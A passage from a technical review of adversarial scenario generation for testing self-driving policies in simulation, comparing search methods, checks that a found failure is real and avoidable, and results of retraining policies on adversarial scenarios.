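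That version had to read the simulator's internal state and needed a separate run for every starting position. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) removed both requirements and applied the new version to a scenario with a pedestrian crossing the road. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reported that the search still tended to find collisions no driver could have avoided and kept returning the same types of failure. Both weaknesses follow from the objective, which measures how probable the disturbances are but not whether the policy responded badly or whether the failure is new. The paper therefore added rewards for improper driving by the ego vehicle, judged by a formal set of safe-distance rules, and for paths unlike those already found.

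Adaptive stress testing favors likely failures, so it doesn't compete directly with a search for maximum deviation. It would rank a mild, plausible collision above a severe one that requires a pedestrian to behave very strangely, and most developers would want to fix the plausible one first.

### Rules against optimisers in SafeBench

*SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways to generate scenarios in CARLA, covering eight common pre-crash situations, such as a car running a red light, with ten routes for each. The methods first searched for scenarios that made a stand-in policy collide. The team then ran every scenario against four other policies and kept those that made at least two of them collide.

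| Generator | How it searches | Collisions with the stand-in | Scenarios kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-collide | Reinforcement learning over starting positions | 48.9% | 60.1% |
| *AdvSim* | Bayesian optimisation of other cars' paths | 62.0% | 73.1% |
| CARLA scenario generator | Hand-written rules with a grid search over their parameters | 67.0% | 85.5% |
| Adversarial trajectory optimisation | Particle swarm search within explicit constraints | 73.4% | 82.1% |

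(In a particle swarm, a group of candidate scenarios moves through the parameter space, each one drawn towards the best points that it and the others have found.)

The rule-based generator beat Bayesian optimisation in five of the eight situations, lost in two and tied in one. Its rules encoded what makes each situation dangerous, so it had only a few numbers left to search. It did badly on lane changes, with 32.2% against 65.0%, which suggests its rules for them missed the dangerous version of the manoeuvre. Its scenarios also transferred best between policies, probably because the rules were not fitted to any one of them.

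The comparison provides little evidence about gradients because it included no gradient method. The four policies were also crude, and each received only four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, its forward speed, its rate of turn and a signal for a vehicle ahead. They collided in 60% to 83% of the scenarios that the team kept. Policies with so little information have few subtle weaknesses for an optimiser to find, and a simple script will make them fail about as well as any other method.

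### Contests from 2025 and 2026

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, claim a success rate 25% above black-box methods and 2% above *KING*. Their method adds a term for the speed difference between the cars to a cost much like *KING*'s, and follows the same protocol of 80 routes. With one adversary, they report 86.25% for *SAGA* and 67.50% for CMA-ES. Hanselmann and colleagues published exactly these figures for *KING* and CMA-ES in 2022, so *SAGA* has no lead over *KING* with one adversary. With four adversaries, *SAGA*'s best setting reached 80.0%, against *KING*'s published 78.75%, a difference of one route in 80.

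The matching CMA-ES figure suggests that Wang and colleagues reused the old baseline results. If so, their claim of faster searches is hard to assess, because they used an RTX 4090 and the 2022 comparison ran on a much slower RTX 2080 Ti. The paper's only support for the view that gradients beat black-box search on this benchmark is whatever evidence it repeats from *KING*.

Guo and colleagues compare more recent methods, all of which start from recorded traffic. On the nuScenes recordings, their guided diffusion model caused collisions in 60.3% of drives, and STRIVE, the strongest competitor, in 51.3%. STRIVE also sent vehicles off the road in 3.3% of drives, compared with 0.14% for the diffusion model. A third method, CTG, produced the most realistic traffic but had a collision rate of only 1.2%. Ranking the methods by collisions alone would leave out their differences in realism and off-road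 driving.

Guo and colleagues also tested choosing at random which vehicles to control, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. The collision rate was 28.6%, compared with 53.6% when they chose vehicles by how closely their paths interacted and discarded those that could not plausibly interfere.

*Dynasto* (2026) scores each method by the number of valid and distinct failures it finds within a fixed testing budget, using formal rules to decide which are valid. A learned adversary controls another vehicle, while a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the best candidates, searches over the starting conditions. The combination found up to 70% more valid failures than the learned adversary alone, and the genetic algorithm clearly outperformed choosing the starting conditions at random. This score is closer to what a developer needs than the one used in *KING*, which stops at the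 first collision on each route and doesn't check whether that collision resembles earlier ones.

### What makes a comparison fair

Giving each method the same number of rollouts favours gradient methods, because each of their rounds also includes a backward pass. It is usually better to give each method equal computing time, as *KING* did, which allowed about 130 rollouts per route for random search and about 95 for the direct gradient. The 2023 study gave both methods 50 rollouts. If a gradient round took three times as long as a plain one, equal time would have allowed 150 random draws, raising the expected ratio for five million parameters from 0.10% to 0.12%. The choice of budget therefore makes no practical difference for paint, but it could decide a close comparison over a few hundred commands.

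The budget for each method should also include set-up. Building a surrogate requires photographs and training time, and Nie and colleagues note that an adversary trained by reinforcement learning against one driving system may need extensive retraining for the next. But a tester can spread this work over many searches.

A tester can easily handicap a random baseline by accident. If the tester draws a new steering error for each of 80 time steps, the errors largely cancel, and the car's heading changes by about nine times a typical error. A single random error held for the whole drive changes the heading by 80 times a typical error. Both methods are random search, but the second explores far more of the road with only two numbers per car, one for steering and one for acceleration, instead of 160. A convincing comparison would tune the baseline's step size and smoothness as carefully as the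 new method's settings.

*KING*'s direct gradient doesn't use the policy's internals, so it gained no unfair advantage from access to them. When a gradient method does use a network's weights, beating a method that uses only the network's outputs should not count in its favor unless the tester will actually have those weights.

Papers report gains in different ways. *KING*'s 20% is a relative improvement, while the 9.01% that Guo and colleagues report over STRIVE is a difference in percentage points, equivalent to a relative improvement of about 18%. Rates from separate papers are not comparable either. STRIVE made a planner crash in 27.4% of altered scenes in its own study and in 51.3% of drives in Guo and colleagues' study.

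### Estimating how often a policy fails

Random sampling can estimate how often a policy will fail on real roads if the scenarios come from a distribution that matches real traffic. With $n$ drives and a small true failure rate $p$, the relative standard error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. Measuring a rate of one in 10,000 to within 10% would take a million drives.

Importance sampling can reduce this number. If $p(\theta)$ is the distribution of scenarios in real traffic and $q(\theta)$ the more dangerous one that the tester draws from, the weighted estimate is

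$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\theta_i\text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i)}.$$

Suppose a single number, normally distributed in real traffic, measures how abruptly another car cuts in, and the policy fails when it is more than four standard deviations above the mean. The failure rate is then 3.2 in 100,000, and plain sampling needs about 3.2 million drives to estimate it with a standard error of 10% of that rate. If the tester centres the sampling distribution on the failure boundary, about 450 drives are enough.

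But if the policy also failed below minus four, for cars that merge unusually slowly, the shifted draws would almost never include those cases. The estimate would be half the true rate, and nothing in the 450 results would reveal the error. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that methods of this kind can consistently underestimate the risk of complex systems. A gradient search can help by locating failure regions for the sampler to cover, though it is not guaranteed to find them all.

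The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes sampling methods that alter the behaviour of surrounding vehicles and need far fewer simulated miles than plain sampling. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute a speed-up of several orders of magnitude to a version that uses learned background drivers.

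### When fixed scripts are the better choice

Scripts have advantages that collision rates don't measure. An engineer can read "a car enters from the left at 8 metres a second" and judge at once whether the policy should have handled the situation, which is hard to do with a list of 640 commands. Running the same script on every new version also shows whether an old fault has returned. Li and colleagues list interpretability, compliance with regulations and a match with real patterns of risk among the strengths of rule-based scenarios.

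Testers can combine searches with scripted tests. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) uses a search to find critical scenarios for virtual approval tests, and describes how testers can repeat them on a proving ground. It also argues that critical scenarios alone may be enough to approve an established system, but that a system still in development also needs continual tests in everyday traffic. A policy that is unfit to drive because it brakes for shadows might still pass all the near-crash tests.

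The table matches the methods to the cases that the evidence supports, with the last column giving the main risk.

| What the tester needs | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The worst paint or texture, with thousands of values or more | Gradient search through the renderer and policy | The failure exists only in the surrogate |
| Collisions with several other cars whose every command can vary | Direct gradient through the vehicle model | The search settles on a poor attacker |
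| Large deviation without contact, from a black-box policy | Local black-box search, or a surrogate of the policy | Many rollouts, or a surrogate that reacts wrongly |
| The worst case over one to about ten parameters | Grid search or Bayesian optimisation | The parameters leave out the real danger |
| Any failure of an early, weak policy | Random draws | Hard cases stay hidden |
| The most probable failure in a long interaction | Adaptive stress testing | Repeated or unavoidable collisions |
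| The failure rate in real traffic | Random sampling, with importance sampling for rare failures | A wrong traffic model or a missed failure region |
| A comparison of versions or products, or evidence for a regulator | Fixed scripts | Developers tune the policy to the test |

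## Checking that a failure is real and retraining on it

A search produces a list of scenarios in which the policy failed in the search's own simulator. Six checks help a tester decide which of those failures count. The first few need only extra rollouts, so it makes sense to run them before spending time judging behaviour or retraining the policy.

### Replaying the failure in the target system

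The tester first runs the scenario with the same version of the policy in the system that the surrogate approximates, such as CARLA or a real car. If the policy drives there much as it does without the attack, the failure is an artifact of the surrogate.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* searched for attacks using a surrogate of each planner, then tested the real planners on rendered video of the 50 attacks it kept. SparseDrive collided with the attacker in 32 of its 50 scenes, and DiffusionDrive in 26. Counting every attack as a failure would have almost doubled DiffusionDrive's true number of failures. The team rendered each clip with the ego vehicle on a safe escape path, so the replay presumably tested the paths the planners chose rather than a full closed-loop drive.

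A collision rate also means little unless the tester names the policy. *ScenePilot* generated 100 unprotected left turns (turns across oncoming traffic without a dedicated signal) against CARLA's built-in autopilot and replayed them on seven driving policies. It reports an average collision rate of 49%, compared with 38% for scenarios *KING* generated the same way. But the autopilot crashed in only 11% of the *ScenePilot* replays, AIM-BEV in 15% and TransFuser in 16%. A rule-based CARLA agent raised the average by crashing in 77%, as did three simple policies that each receive only four numbers as input and crashed in 57% to 88%.

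### Shifted starts and a visible failure

Next, the tester repeats the drive from slightly different starting points, such as a few centimetres to one side. A failure that vanishes when the start shifts depends on one exact sequence of views or one exact meeting time, and it will rarely recur on a road. If the policy fails from all of ten random starts, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that it fails from at least 74% of such starts, because a lower rate would produce ten failures in a row less than 5% of the time. With five failures out of five, the tester can claim a rate of only about 55% or more.

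The tester then checks for a lane departure or collision. If the car stays in its lane and touches nothing, the candidate is not a failure, however high its total deviation. In traffic, it also helps to record which car ran into which, since a car hit from behind may have been driving correctly.

### Whether any driver could have avoided the crash

A crash is evidence against a policy only if some feasible driving would have avoided it. Hanselmann and colleagues tested this by having a rule-based expert drive the ego vehicle while the other cars repeated the paths found by the search. With four adversaries, the search produced a collision in roughly 80% of the scenarios. The expert failed in about 20% of the scenarios, so it could not avoid about a quarter of the collisions.

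A scenario is solvable if the expert drives it safely, but a crash doesn't prove that it is unsolvable, because a better driver might have escaped. The expert also has information that no driver has. It gets the state of the other cars from the simulator and forecasts their movements accurately, so it can start braking before a camera would reveal any danger. The true share of unsolvable scenarios could therefore be lower or higher than 20%.

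*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* uses a geometric search instead of an expert. The search holds the attacker's path fixed and looks for the ego path with the most clearance. That path must stay on the road, avoid all other traffic, respect the car's dynamics and still lead towards the route's goal. The candidates range from braking to accelerating and from left to right. The method rejects a scenario if no path stays at least four metres from the attacker after a one-second reaction delay, which was the case for 15% of attacks.

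The one-second delay makes this test harder to pass, since a car at 15 metres a second covers 15 metres before it starts to respond. The four-metre margin is also strict. Cars in neighbouring lanes often pass with their centres 3.5 metres apart, so the solver would reject a scenario if the only escape was to move over one lane and pass alongside the attacker. But the solver is given the attacker's whole path in advance, and the paper does not specify when the delay begins. If it begins at the start of the clip, the escape can start before the attacker has done anything unusual.

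*ScenePilot* builds the test into the search. At every time step, it compares the gap between the ego vehicle and the adversary with the shortest gap from which braking alone could still prevent contact. For a following car with speed $v_r$ and maximum braking $a_r$, and a car ahead with speed $v_f$ and maximum braking $a_f$, the shortest gap is

$$d=\max\Big(\frac{v_r^2}{2a_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_f},\ \frac{(v_r-v_f)^2}{2(a_r-a_f)}\Big).$$

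The first expression compares the two stopping distances. The second applies when the speeds match, which is when two moving cars come closest. Suppose the follower is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The follower needs 25 metres to stop and the car ahead needs 28, so the first expression is negative. But the cars would still collide before stopping if they started less than 3.1 metres apart.

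A feasibility score then combines the shortfall in the forward and sideways directions, after allowing for how far the car could still swerve before contact. While the score is above a threshold, the adversary's training rewards danger. When the score falls below the threshold, or is about to, the training rewards making the situation survivable again. In a scenario where a car runs a red light, the adversary caused collisions in 37% of drives using only the method's prediction of danger, 75% using only the feasibility score, and 93% using both.

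The distance formula can be too strict. When the follower can brake harder than the car ahead, the second expression is never smaller than the first, so it sets the limit even if both cars would stop before their speeds matched. If the car ahead brakes at 7 m/s² in the example, a gap of 8.9 metres is enough, but the formula requires 12.5. Other simplifications make the score too generous. It assumes drivers react instantly, and it includes only the two cars, so a swerve into a wall or a third car can count as an escape.

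*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates video of dangerous traffic. Like *AdvSim*, it uses a simpler rule that requires the ego vehicle's recorded path to stay free of collisions. This guarantees that a safe path exists but excludes every scene in which the ego vehicle must react to avoid a collision.

The rejection rates of 20% and 15% do not show which search produced fairer attacks, because both the attacks and the tests differ. For a finished list of scenarios, the escape solver is probably the most useful of these tests, since it allows for reaction time and gives the tester a path to inspect.

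### Whether the other road user behaves plausibly

A scenario can be survivable and still depend on behaviour that no real person shows. To check for this, the tester can replace the adversary with a realistic model of a driver or pedestrian and search again over timing and starting positions. If the failure never returns, it depended on the adversary's unrealistic behaviour. Skipping this check can waste effort, and a policy trained against unrealistic opponents may become too timid for real traffic.

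*Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* tested this objection with a simulated car approaching a zebra crossing. The search over arrival times covered 100 simulated pedestrians who differed in perception, decision-making and movement. The measure of each miss was the time between the pedestrian and the car passing the same point. That gap fell below the safety limit of 1.5 seconds for only eight pedestrians, and for those eight only on some runs.

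The researchers then tuned one setting, the distance at which the car begins an emergency stop. They tuned it separately on the eight close calls, on eight random pedestrians, and on a rule-based jaywalker who may dash out, freeze in the road or turn back. The tuning minimised delay, provided that the gap stayed above 1.5 seconds and the car never braked harder than 2.5 m/s². The table shows how each version of the car performed with the same 100 human-like pedestrians.

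| Tuned on | Mean gap (s) | Smallest gap (s) | Drives with sudden braking | Average delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.48 | 1.05 | 83% | 0.12 |
| Close calls | 4.96 | 1.80 | 17% | 0.05 |
| Random pedestrians | 5.32 | 1.23 | 11% | 0.04 |
| Jaywalker | 5.52 | 1.62 | 38% | 0.25 |

The car tuned on the jaywalker braked so early that its delay was five times that of the car tuned on the close calls, and it braked suddenly more than twice as often. This supports the objection, but the extra delay is only a fifth of a second per crossing. The eight close calls were also among the 100 test cases, which gives the car tuned on them an advantage in the smallest-gap column. The study tuned only one setting at one crossing, so it cannot show how much a neural network policy would overreact.

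### Grouping duplicates

Finally, the tester groups failures that share a cause. Hanselmann and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the solvable collisions into six groups, including cut-ins, head-on collisions and crashes at junctions. With k-means, the user chooses the number of groups, so the policy may have more or fewer than six faults.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* classifies each attack by the attacker's position and heading during the approach and at first contact. Geometry is only a rough guide to which failures are duplicates, because late braking can cause both a rear-end collision and a crash at a junction. If one correction to the policy removes two failures, that is stronger evidence that they are duplicates.

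Duplicates also distort the results of retraining if some end up in the training set and others in the test set. To prevent this, Hanselmann and colleagues kept scenarios with the same ego starting point in the same set.

### Retraining and the old attacks

To retrain a policy, the tester needs an example of correct driving for each failure. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues had their lane-following controller drive past the painted objects in CARLA, recorded 24,000 frames and added them to the original training data. After retraining, the same attacks produced totals of 1,250 on the straight road (down from 1,702), 1,307 on the right turn (down from 2,101) and 1,419 on the left turn (down from 2,240). All three are within about 7% of the original policy's totals with no attack.

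The test drives started from a position that was not in the new data. But the paint, the junction and the routes were the same, so the policy may have learned only to ignore those particular patterns.

Hanselmann and colleagues included a control that shows how misleading such a test can be. They collected about 300 solvable collisions, set aside a fifth, and retrained AIM-BEV on several kinds of data.

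| Extra training data | Collisions, held-out scenarios | Collisions, hand-written junctions | Route completed, hand-written junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.48% | 93.86% |
| Ordinary driving | 57.14% | 19.51% | 95.66% |
| Dangerous scenarios | 28.57% | 6.10% | 91.92% |
| Both | 28.57% | 8.13% | 94.42% |

On the held-out scenarios, collisions fell by 71 points, and ordinary data alone accounted for 43 of those points. The other cars repeated fixed paths, so a small change in speed could be enough to avoid them.

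The hand-written junctions are the more convincing test because nobody had fitted them to the old policy. Retraining on ordinary data did not help there, while a mixture of ordinary and dangerous driving cut collisions by more than half. Training on dangerous scenarios alone gave slightly fewer collisions but reduced how much of the route the policy completed, perhaps because the policy became overcautious. Adding ordinary driving to the training data restored route completion.

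### Which scenarios make the best training data

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* retrained SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive on 50 scenes of one kind at a time, mixed with ordinary driving, and changed only the part of each network that chooses the path. The table gives collision rates in *NeuroNCAP*'s near-crash situations, averaged over three training runs for each retrained version.

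| Scenes used for retraining | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery: the ego vehicle returns to its path, with no attacker | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Rule-based: scripted stationary and oncoming cars | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Challenger-style: an attacker passes close to the recorded drive | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks on the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks on the same planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

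Retraining a planner on attacks against it gave the lowest collision rates, but part of the advantage comes from the examples of correct driving. The attack scenes used example paths from the escape solver, while the rule-based scenes used paths from a different method. When the rule-based scenes also used paths from the escape solver, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%. Better examples therefore account for about 3.5 points of the 15.1-point gap between retraining on rule-based scenes and retraining on attacks against DiffusionDrive, and the scenes themselves account for the other 11.6.

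That 11.6-point difference depended on attacking the same planner that was being retrained. When DiffusionDrive trained on attacks against SparseDrive instead, it ended at 30.8%, the same rate as with rule-based scenes and solved escapes. The choice of planner to attack mattered less for SparseDrive, whose rate fell to 15.7% after training on attacks against DiffusionDrive.

Challenger-style scenes used the human's recorded path as the example to imitate, although that path does not react to the attacker. Training on these scenes lowered DiffusionDrive's collision rate in an open-loop test from 1.67% to 0.63%, the best result of any training data, but did not improve DiffusionDrive in closed loop. Choosing data by the open-loop score would therefore have meant choosing the least useful data.

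Retraining on attacks against the same planner did not give the best results in every situation. *NeuroNCAP* scores each type of encounter out of five, and for oncoming cars these attacks raised SparseDrive's score from 3.69 to 4.01, compared with 4.13 for rule-based scenes and 4.28 for Challenger-style scenes. In ordinary driving, measured on recorded city drives, both planners' collision rates stayed about the same. The largest change was a rise in SparseDrive's average path error from 0.61 to 0.67 metres, which is within the variation between training runs.

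*ScenePilot* reports a larger improvement for one of the simple policies. Retraining on its scenarios lowered the policy's average collision rate from 85.4% to 7.2% on routes excluded from the training data. Training on scenarios from ChatScene, which writes them as code, lowered it to 13.4%. However, the retraining produced a separate policy for each of eight traffic situations, so the result does not show that a single policy could learn to handle all eight.

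### Searching again after retraining

None of these tests used scenarios fitted to the retrained policy. Let $D(\theta,\pi)$ be the deviation that scenario θ causes in policy π, and let $\theta_{\text{old}}$ be the worst scenario found for the old policy. Then

$$\max_{\theta} D(\theta,\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ D(\theta_{\text{old}},\pi_{\text{new}}).$$

Replaying the old attack measures the right-hand side, but how robust the new policy is depends on the left-hand side.

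The difference can be large even in a small example. Suppose two paint values, each between −1 and 1, cause a steering error of $3\theta_1+\theta_2$. The worst paint is (1, 1), with an error of 4. Retraining with the smallest change to the two weights that removes this error gives $\theta_1-\theta_2$. The old attack now has no effect, but a new search finds (1, −1), which causes an error of 2, as it did before retraining. With thousands of paint values and normally distributed weights, the same calculation leaves a worst-case error about 60% as large as the original. A real policy trained on many patterns may generalise better than this, but checking that requires a new search.

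In their experiment with movable objects, Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues searched for attacks again after retraining. The new attacks raised the total deviation in CARLA by 64% on the right turn and 34% on the left turn, so the retrained policy was still vulnerable on two of the three routes. The search could change the objects' positions as well as their colours, so the results don't show whether changing the colours alone would have been enough.

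A better test would be to rerun the paint-only search against the retrained policy with the original budget, add any new failures to the training data, and repeat. If the worst case kept getting less severe over several rounds, that would be much better evidence of progress than replaying old attacks. The tester would also have to measure undisturbed driving after each round, because retraining can make it worse, as it did on the right turn in the 2023 study.
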